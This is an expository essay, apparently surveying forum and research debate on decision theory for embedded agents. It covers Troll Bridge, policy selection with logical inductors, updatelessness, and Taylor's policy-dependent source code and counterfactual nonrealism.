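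Paul Christiano doubted the proof, though he said he had not thought about it carefully. He warned that one has to be very careful with "sufficiently large" and with Löb's theorem. As a test case, he asked what happens when a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth wants the agent to cross and tries to make it do so.

Demski replied that it depends on how the inductor treats proofs. If it prices a statement at 1 as soon as it has a proof, the trader is ruined once the theorem prover starts proving that crossing is bad, and step 4 works. If the price only rises quickly, he would be surprised to get a different result, but he could see how the delay might block the argument. He had already said that he had not gone through his sketch in detail, and he agreed that somebody should check.

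Part of the worry now looks less serious. The ordinary form of Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but the agent has time only for short ones. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded form, which goes back to Critch (2019). Roughly, suppose a formal system proves that, for every large enough limit $k$, a certain statement about $k$ is true if it has a proof within that limit. Then for every large enough $k$, such a proof exists. This supports step 7 but doesn't help with step 4, where Christiano's trader would intervene, because step 4 is about market prices.

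### Whether the agent is reasoning badly

Demski's fuller treatment, *Troll Bridge* (2019), changes the payoffs to 10 for crossing, 0 for staying and −10 for being blown up, and applies the story to several kinds of agent. The troll now punishes anyone who crosses for a "dumb" reason. For an agent that acts on proofs, this means crossing when its formal system is inconsistent, so the problem is related to the earlier counterexample about proof length. For an agent that uses probabilities, it means crossing because of a rule that tells it to take any action to which it has assigned probability zero. Demski points out that this rule, a form of playing chicken with the universe, differs only in degree from random exploration, since both force the agent to try actions it would otherwise rule out.

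The version with probabilities is the more troubling one. An agent that can't prove the bridge is safe and acts only on proofs has some excuse for staying. But an agent with probabilities ought to be able to weigh a small risk against a gain of 10. Instead, it becomes certain that crossing would end in an explosion, and it would stay even if the explosion cost it only 0.000001. An agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a very long time, apparently learning that the bridge is fine, and then find the proof one day and never choose to cross again. (Demski leaves out the proof for this case.)

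A commenter thought the reasoning was sane, since an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency and so must be inconsistent. Demski agreed that this was a fair reading of the agent that relies on proofs, but objected that the reasoning in the other version is circular, and compared it to chess. A player who already knows that a move is typical of beginners may reasonably expect to follow it with more bad moves. But if the only thing wrong with the move is that the player expects to blunder afterwards, and the only reason to expect blunders is having made such a bad move, then the player has no independent reason to avoid it.

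Demski's preferred remedy is for the agent to learn its counterfactuals from experience instead of deducing them. They would have to match what happens whenever the agent really takes the action, but they would not have to follow from logic. An agent that had safely crossed many similar bridges would expect to cross the next one safely. Another commenter worried about an agent that would keep this expectation despite a proof to the contrary. Demski accepted that the agent would have to do so in order to cross, and added that an agent built this way would never actually find the proof.

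That would be the clearest case of policy counterfactuals learned from experience. But the agent's experience has to include some crossings that were not explorations, or it will have seen only explosions. Experience also has to outweigh logical deduction in this case, while the agent still relies on deduction to learn about digits and predictions. An agent that took its own proofs less seriously might escape by luck, but then improving its beliefs would make its decisions worse.

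### How early is early enough?

The commenter also suggested that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the troublesome proof. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its beliefs had time to become reasonable. Troll Bridge is an extreme case of a difficulty that affects the whole method, which depends on choosing $f$ well but includes no theory of how to choose it. Demski had called policy selection "just a dirty trick" for this reason.

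The harm from choosing a policy too early is easy to underestimate when the example is a fair coin. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* compares the method with UDT 2, an informal proposal in which the agent decides for itself how long to think before it commits to a policy. In either scheme, the agent could adopt the policy of thinking longer before really choosing. But to see that this is wise, it needs early beliefs that at least reflect how bad they are, and logical induction doesn't guarantee even that. Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, objects that an agent bound by its early mathematical beliefs may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics, and says he would not build a robot that way. Demski's selector, however, keeps learning as $f(n)$ grows, so it can recover from an early mistake,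 but only as fast as $f$ allows.

Following a reasonable prior can cost an agent a lot of money. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, the agent pays Omega, who returns the next week to ask for money again based on the same coin toss. The agent's prior still assigns each side of the coin a probability of one half, so its calculation still favors paying, and at $100 a week it pays $5,200 in a year.

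Wyeth's alternative is an agent that chooses policies evidentially but uses everything it currently knows, including mathematics. This agent would do well on problems like Newcomb's as long as it anticipated them. It would refuse to pay Omega when the demand depended on a digit it had already calculated. If it could rewrite itself freely from the moment of its creation, it might still make a foolish commitment before it knew much.

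Richard Ngo asked whether more stages would help, with beliefs at stage $f(f(n))$ determining how to use the beliefs at stage $f(n)$, which in turn determine how to use those at stage $n$. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on this problem, replied that he had tried some of this and that it does not remove the difficulty. More stages give the agent more chances to avoid learning what it would rather not know, but they also give more control to the beliefs it holds at the first stage, when it knows very little.

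Soto argues that no general solution exists. An agent chooses too early if it has taken in too little information, and too late if it has taken in too much. To stop at the right moment, it would have to know which information to take in. It could work that out by thinking for a long time, but by then it would already have updated on everything. Otherwise, it would have to be lucky enough to start with the right prior.

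In the discussion of Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid learning, because learning just means responding to new information as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that the agent can know whatever it likes, but it still has to decide in advance whether its action should depend on a given fact. Making the action depend on the fact lets the agent respond well to more situations, but may also let others exploit the dependence. No rule for making this choice is independent of the agent's prior, and agents with different priors will choose differently.

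A commenter there proposed that the agent update on everything it calculates but not on what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still take one box in realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. It would lose the mugging over a digit of pi, but the commenter accepted this because such muggings seem rare. Soto doubted that the line between calculation and observation is sharp. He also thought that the same issue could arise in less exotic cases, such as bargaining between agents, since some agents might gain by committing themselves before working out what the others would do.

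Soto's argument seems right, but it only concerns a method that would work for every agent and every problem. As Soto acknowledges, some choice of $f$ might still work well on the problems an agent is likely to meet. Demski likewise suggests looking at human intuitions about which facts to be updateless about. If $f$ is chosen to suit likely problems, the theory has to include the designer's judgment about which problems are likely, just as someone had to decide where the arrows went in a causal graph.

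### Observations one can't plan for

Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of posts on updateless decision theory for agents with limited computation, explains why the agent can't simply include its own calculations in the policy. Diffractor distinguishes plannable observations, for which the agent can work out a response beforehand and write it in a table, from unplanned observations, which also affect what the agent does but have no entry in the table.

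An agent can plan in advance how to respond to each sensor reading. But to fill in the table of responses, it has to estimate how well each response would turn out and how a response in one situation affects the others. An agent with ten binary readings has 1,024 possible situations, so there are about a million such effects, even counting only those between pairs of situations. If the agent's calculations had given different estimates, it would have written a different table. In that sense, it observes the results of its calculations and reacts to them without a plan.

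The agent could try to plan for its estimates as well. The table would then need entries for cases such as "the room is cold, and I have estimated that heating it would raise my utility by 0.03". But choosing a good entry for that case requires further estimates, which the table doesn't yet cover, and adding entries for those would require still more.

The same thing happens in Demski's construction. The later beliefs, $\mathbb{P}_n$, are plannable because the policy takes them as input. The earlier beliefs, at stage $f(n)$, contain the estimates of what each policy leads to, and they are not plannable because the agent just acts on them. So the agent is updateless about what it learns after choosing its policy but relies on ordinary updating for its policy counterfactuals.

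Diffractor doesn't conclude that updatelessness is hopeless, but sets a more modest standard. An agent that receives information it didn't plan for should do at least as well as if it had committed to an action in advance and ignored that information. Otherwise, its ability to think is harming it. The algorithm in the series uses the agent's current estimates to gradually improve its response to each situation it can plan for, taking into account the effects on other situations. Diffractor proves that the algorithm meets a standard of this kind, but only under strong assumptions, and could not get it to work by plugging in a logical inductor directly. Demski had similarly suggested in 2019 that an agent might learn to behave as if it were updateless instead of starting from a fixed prior.

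### The 2025 revision

Demski's assessment has become less favourable. In *Understanding Trust*, a study of whether agents would want to modify themselves, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call the prior of an agent with limited computation "terrible". They say that logical induction does not support a suitable version of updateless decision theory, and that the version Demski and Soto obtained by adding conditions is not very good.

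They use another variant of counterfactual mugging to show what they want instead. Omega tosses a biased coin, asks for $10 on heads, and pays $100 on tails if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent doesn't know the bias, but it sees some practice tosses first. In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses. The best policy is to use them to estimate the chance of heads, and to pay if it is below 10/11. In the other version, Omega considers what the agent would do after every possible set of practice tosses, weighted by how probable each set is. The best policy is to ignore the practice tosses and pay. So an updateless agent with a good prior behaves as if it had updated, unless someone's prediction depends on its not updating.

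Demski and his co-authors would like an agent to treat its calculations in the same way, so that a terrible prior does little harm in ordinary problems. The agent then needs to know what counts as an observation when it calculates. The natural candidate is its complete list of beliefs, which are the market's current prices, but a sentence stating all of them is far longer than any sentence the market has priced. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that extends its beliefs to such long sentences in an orderly way. Demski and his co-authors conjecture that this and a few other conditions would be enough, but they present these ideas as preliminary.

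They have also moved away from choosing whole policies. An agent that uses UDT 1.1 never wants to modify itself in a fair environment, but they find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in advance with one enormous calculation. Nobody could build a capable agent that way, since a real agent has to do new thinking when it meets a new situation. They therefore hope to adapt UDT 1.0, which chooses one output at a time. The agent would still condition on statements such as "my policy returns $a$ on this input", and would need sensible beliefs about what follows from each. In 2017, exploration was meant to supply those beliefs. The 2025 proposal would instead get them by requiring the agent's beliefs about long sentences to agree with its beliefs about short ones, but nobody has yet proved that this works.

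## Attempts to make the unchosen policies consistent possibilities

The objection that an agent can compute only one policy assumes that the agent stays the same program whichever policy it considers. If $A$ outputs $\pi^{*}$, then there is no possible world in which $A$ outputs a different policy $\pi$. But there may well be possible worlds in which the machine runs another program that outputs $\pi$. An agent that takes "if my policy were $\pi$" to be about those worlds doesn't suppose anything contradictory. Taylor proposed this reply, which she calls policy-dependent source code, as an alternative to logical counterfactuals.

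### A robot that reads its own code

In Taylor's example, a robot learns some physics and finds out that it is a machine running a program called A. It believes it can take either action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A on the observations it had at the time and gets X. It still wants to say it could have taken Y, so it imagines a world with the same physics and observations in which A returned Y. There is no such world, because what A returns on given observations is a mathematical fact.

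Taylor thinks the robot made its mistake before it reached the impossible world, when it tried to change what it did while holding fixed what it had read in its own code. No consistent world allows both, because one program can't have two policies. If the robot had been disposed to take Y at that point, its policy would have been different, so it would have been running a different program, B. It would then have read "B", not "A", when it looked at its code.

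This makes the robot's early observations depend on what it would do later. Decision theorists usually assume instead that an agent's observations up to a given time depend only on what it did before then, which Taylor calls linear interactive causality. For example, a heating controller's reading at noon may depend on whether it fired the boiler at eleven, but not on whether it would fire the boiler at one. But a robot's source code already determines what it will do on Tuesday, so if the robot reads that code on Monday, what it sees depends on what it will do the next day.

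A policy can still contain the entry "on reading 'A', take Y". But a robot with that policy isn't running A, so it never reads "A" or uses the entry. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor has the same structure, because an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it. A commenter compared the source code to Omega, and Taylor agreed that learning "my code is A" is much like learning that Omega has predicted the agent will do what A does.

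The proposal therefore suits an agent that compares whole policies before taking its observations into account. For each policy, the agent considers what a program with that policy would read, do and receive. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent proves that A takes the five. "If A takes the ten, the payoff is 0" is then vacuously true, but the agent doesn't need that statement, because it considers a program that does take the ten, and that program receives 10. Taylor concludes that the agent can ignore spurious proofs and doesn't need to play chicken with the universe.

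However, Taylor also says that the agent's model of the world may map each policy to a distribution over what the agent will observe, and that physics constrains this model but doesn't fully determine it. Such a model already contains policy counterfactuals. Taylor's proposal makes them consistent, but the agent still needs a source for them.

### Who wrote the other program?

Demski was not persuaded that imagining different code was much better than imagining the same code running differently. If the programmers wrote A and the machine contains B, the code still conflicts with the process that produced it. He thought the proposal only moved such conflicts further back, and he doubted that anyone could remove them entirely.

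Taylor answered that a robot that reads "B" should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B, which means something about them was different, and so on into the past. The chain ends at different initial conditions, different laws of physics, a random event that went another way, or a different fact about which agent in the universe the robot is. None of these is a logical contradiction. Taylor admitted that she had not worked the theory out, but she thought it had better prospects than a theory of logical counterfactuals, which has to deal with incoherent worlds no matter how well it is developed.

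Philosophers have a similar dispute about human choice. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz describes two intuitions: if you had acted differently, no law of nature would have been violated, and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. If the laws are deterministic, these intuitions seem incompatible, and many philosophers think that rejecting either one causes trouble for causal decision theory. Gallow argued in 2023 that one can keep both, but Schwarz is not convinced. Taylor's robot can give up either intuition. A different early universe is a lot to suppose for one action, but it involves no contradiction, so Taylor seems to have answered the charge that the agent must reason from a logical falsehood.

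Demski also asked whether the agent was supposed to update on logical facts. If not, it has no reason to trust its beliefs about which program has which policy, since it can learn this only by calculating. Taylor said her agent updates on what it calculates but not on what it observes. A commenter proposed the same combination to Soto, and it has the same drawback in the mugging over a digit of pi.

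### Changing a single output

One commenter suggested a simpler version. In the imagined world, the robot runs A′, which is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. The commenter had worked on the programming language described in *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021). That language has an operator like Pearl's $do$ for questions about the past, such as how likely it is that twice the dose of a drug would have worked when the original dose did not.

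The suggestion generalises Pearl's twin networks, in which one model contains an actual and a counterfactual copy of the same situation. *Typed abstractions for causal probabilistic programming* has a small example. A car has fuel with probability 0.8 and a charged battery with probability 0.9, and it starts only if it has both. Suppose that it doesn't start, and its owner asks whether it would have started with fuel. The counterfactual car has fuel by stipulation and shares its battery with the actual car. Since the failure to start is some evidence of a flat battery, the answer is

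$$P(\text{would have started}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.64$$

and not the 0.9 that one would have said before trying the key. For the robot, the two copies of the world share everything that the change of program does not affect, and A′ replaces A in one of them.

If the robot has read its own code, adding a line that returns Y on reading "A" would have no effect, because the robot would now read the text of A′. The new line must instead refer to the program that contains it, which quining makes possible. So even with the smallest edit, the two worlds differ in what the robot reads as well as in what it does.

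Taylor accepted this as one form of her proposal, the one that changes the code as little as possible. Another commenter objected that if something caused the agent to have its code, then different code requires a different cause, and nobody had addressed that. A twin network deals with this by cutting the arrow from the programmers to the code. In the resulting model, the programmers still wrote A but the machine contains A′, with no cause for the difference. This breaks a causal regularity, which is less serious than breaking a law of arithmetic.

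Chris Leong, another writer on the forum, had earlier discussed such edits in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*. It distinguishes "raw" counterfactuals, which are consistent, from "decision" counterfactuals, which causal decision theory makes by surgery at the moment of choice. In a decision counterfactual, you are the kind of person who defects until the moment of decision, when you magically cooperate. Leong regards this as inconsistent but useful, because it approximates a raw counterfactual without having to alter the world all the way back in time.

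### Worlds in which the program turns right

Following the change back can do harm, though, as Demski argued with another example. An agent chooses many times between going left, which has always paid 10, and going right, which pays 5. Its program goes left. To evaluate going right, Taylor's agent has to imagine a program that would go right even after left has paid well so many times. The most probable worlds that contain such a program may be very unlike the real one, perhaps because going right usually pays 100 in them.

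Suppose the agent thinks that, if it goes right, there is a probability $p$ that it lives in such a world, and that otherwise it will get 5. Going right is then worth

$$100p + 5(1-p) = 5 + 95p$$

which is more than 10 if $p$ is above about 0.053. The agent goes right and gets 5. It was looking for a consistent world in which it goes right, and the one it found tells it nothing useful about the choice it faces.

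Demski then applied the argument to a series of choices, using an example with programs numbered by $N$. Program $N$ normally goes left, but a hard-coded exception makes it go right if at least $N$ turns have passed and it has gone right on at most one in $N$ of them. The example assumes that 10% of the worlds that produce these programs are much better than the real one. By about $N = 10$, there should be such a program in a very attractive world. Whenever the agent's share of right turns falls to a tenth, it must go right to keep behaving like that program. It would keep going right on about a tenth of its turns and average 9.5 instead of 10, in a problem that any sensible learner should master.

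Demski conceded that his account of how such an agent might reason was loose. The argument seems to need worlds whose benefits appear late. If a good world's benefits would appear at the first right turn, a single payment of 5 would rule that world out, and the agent wouldn't be tempted again until it considered a program with a larger $N$. Its losses would then become rarer with time. Even so, the example shows that consistency alone doesn't make an imagined world relevant to a decision.

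Taylor replied that the alternative, using logical counterfactuals, is stranger. An agent deciding what to do has some idea, $U$, of its own utility function. If it considers going right on the tenth turn, then either going right maximises $U$, or the agent is maximising something else, or it isn't a maximiser at all. A logical counterfactual keeps the program fixed as a maximiser of $U$, so the agent has to suppose that going right maximises $U$, although everything it knows indicates that going left does. Taylor finds this the hardest of the three possibilities to imagine. She thinks an agent that resolves to go right on the hundredth turn should expect to learn that its code is not a pure optimiser's.

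She is probably right about which supposition is strangest, but Demski's objection doesn't depend on that. He worried that the imagined world might be better or worse than the real one for reasons unrelated to the choice. A logically impossible world in which the program turns right and still gets 5 would at least give the agent the right answer.

Taylor noticed the similarity to the puzzle in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The more odd exceptions an agent makes, the more evidence it has that it came from an unusual process that makes agents with complicated utility functions. She expected policy-dependent source code to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, since both treat what sort of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. The evidential agent with the kitten gives up a small pleasure to avoid evidence of a parasite, much as Demski's agent gives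 up 5 to get evidence that it lives in a rich world. After this explanation, Demski found the approach more plausible but still expected it to fail on his example.

The minimal edit does not have this problem. If A′ replaces A and the payoffs stay the same, going right yields 5 and the agent goes left. But the edit leaves out how a machine would come to run A′. In effect, Taylor's original version conditions on the program, while the minimal version intervenes on it, so evidential and causal decision theorists still disagree even after agreeing to imagine only consistent worlds.

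### No fact about the other choice

Taylor favoured counterfactual nonrealism before she proposed policy-dependent source code. On this view, which came up in her debate with Demski about $A(o) = a$, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The agent reasons about its options while it doesn't know which one it will take. Once it has acted, the other possibilities are gone, and nobody needs to describe them.

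*Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*, a post by Taylor, applies this view to standard problems. The agent believes that it runs on a computer, C, and that C therefore does whatever the agent does. In her version of the prisoner's dilemma, a second computer, C′, starts in the same state as C and follows the same dynamics. The agent gets 10 if C′ cooperates, plus 1 if C defects. It can deduce from its beliefs that both computers will cooperate if it cooperates and both will defect if it defects. It therefore compares 10 with 1 and cooperates, without supposing that a known computation gave a different result. The agent also takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

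The results are worse where an agent has to ignore what it has seen. In counterfactual mugging, Taylor's agent refuses to pay once it has seen the coin, although it would have chosen to pay before the toss. It also pays in XOR blackmail. Taylor suggests that solving the mugging may require giving up the assumption that an agent has a single life with one observation and one action at each step, but does not develop the suggestion.

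Nonrealism is therefore not by itself a defence of policy selection. An agent could apply it to policies by choosing before it observes anything, while it is still uncertain about its whole policy. Demski thought that conditional probabilities would express nonrealism better than logical conditionals, but that an updateless agent would then need to condition on conditionals and face the complications of the happy dance problem.

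The view also works only if the agent's uncertainty lasts until it acts. Taylor later modeled this in linear logic, a system in which using an assumption uses it up. (The usual illustration is a vending machine, where a dollar spent on a candy bar can't also buy a gumball.) The agent begins with a single "start" token, which it can exchange for the five-dollar bill or for the ten. It can construct a proof for each exchange but can carry out only one. It can infer that its program returns "ten" only after taking the ten, so it can't use facts about its program to rule out an option in advance.

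Taylor acknowledges that the model fails if the program must answer within a fixed number of steps, as programs on real machines often must. The agent could then run the program for that many steps, learn what it was going to do, and do the opposite, which would make its beliefs inconsistent. One could reply that an agent with a deadline rarely has time to simulate itself as well, but then nonrealism would depend on how much computing power the agent has.

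Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, give a more general reason for leaving out impossible options. They argue that a theory for an agent that is part of the physical world should let it represent every proposition it can entertain, including propositions about itself, but should exclude events that it considers impossible. They prefer the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which assigns probabilities and values to propositions, to Leonard Savage's classical framework, partly because Jeffrey–Bolker doesn't force an agent to consider what it takes to be impossible. This seems sensible for an agent that is still undecided, but if the agent has ruled out a policy for a bad reason, the framework leaves that policy's value undefined, so the agent can't use it to discover the mistake.

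Demski has suggested that an evidential agent could keep such a value if conditional probability is treated as a basic notion, as the philosopher Alan Hájek argues it should be, instead of being defined as a ratio. An agent certain that it will take the five could then still believe that it would get 10 if it took the ten. Demski claims that such an agent can be immune to both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. But the laws of probability would equally allow it to believe that it would get 0, so the benefit depends on the agent having the right beliefs about an event it considers impossible.

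Taylor first preferred nonrealism, then switched to policy-dependent source code because nonrealism makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice when they know different amounts. After working on linear logic, she went back to nonrealism, though without much confidence, because she had become more worried that policy-dependent source code needs a collection of deterministic universes when the agent lives in only one. She has since said that policy-dependent source code works less well than she had thought.

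Leong has moved towards both of her alternatives. He became keener on thinking in policies because of a game in which Omega asks for $100 however a coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. A policy of always paying earns $9,900, while agents who consider only the side they see get nothing. A critic replied that an agent's responses to the two sides are almost certain to match, so it can pay out of self-interest without considering policies. Leong accepted this and suggested raising the demand to $200 on tails only, so that being willing to pay on heads would no longer guarantee paying on tails.

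### Which program, and on which machine?

Even if consistent worlds are enough, the agent still has to choose among them. A commenter pointed out that an agent asking what would have happened if it had done Y must assume some other program, and that nothing determines which one. Taylor agreed that this remains a theoretical problem, but said that the choice of program doesn't matter in most decision problems and that sometimes there is a family of programs one can assume.

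It matters when other agents respond to how a program works as well as to what it does. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem studies the agent's code for one minute and fills the closed box only if it can confirm in that time that the agent will take one box. A two-line program that takes one box gets $1,000,000. A program that makes the same choice after an hour of calculation gets nothing. These programs have the same policy, so "if my policy were to take one box" has no single value until somebody says which program the agent would be running. (The troll under the bridge is a similar case. Taylor notes that many ways of changing the code, such as inserting special cases, are "stupid", and a troll could punish them.)

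Even a fully specified edit can be made in more than one place. Suppose two copies of A, a program that defects, play the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, and let A′ be A edited to cooperate. If A′ replaces A on one machine, the other machine still defects and the cooperator gets 0. If A′ replaces A in the file from which both machines loaded their program, both cooperate and each gets 2. Both worlds are consistent, but the first gives the values in $\text{Env}_2$ and the second gives those in $\text{Env}_1$.

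Taylor's original proposal gives some guidance here, because the value of cooperating depends on how the machine would have come to run a program that cooperates. If both machines loaded the same file, the most likely explanation is that the file was different, so cooperating is worth about 2. But if two programmers wrote A independently, one of them could have decided differently without changing what the other wrote, so the agent may expect close to 0. A nonrealist agent can cooperate in both cases if it believes that the machines will act alike and hasn't yet worked out that its program defects.

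So critics of policy selection can no longer object that the unchosen policies are impossible, at least when the agent imagines different programs, but they can still ask what else changes when the policy does. Leong has suggested that there may be several reasonable definitions of a counterfactual, and that social norms decide which we accept. That may be true of how people talk, but the definition affects how much the two copies earn, which is more if they evaluate cooperation by editing the file than by editing a single machine.
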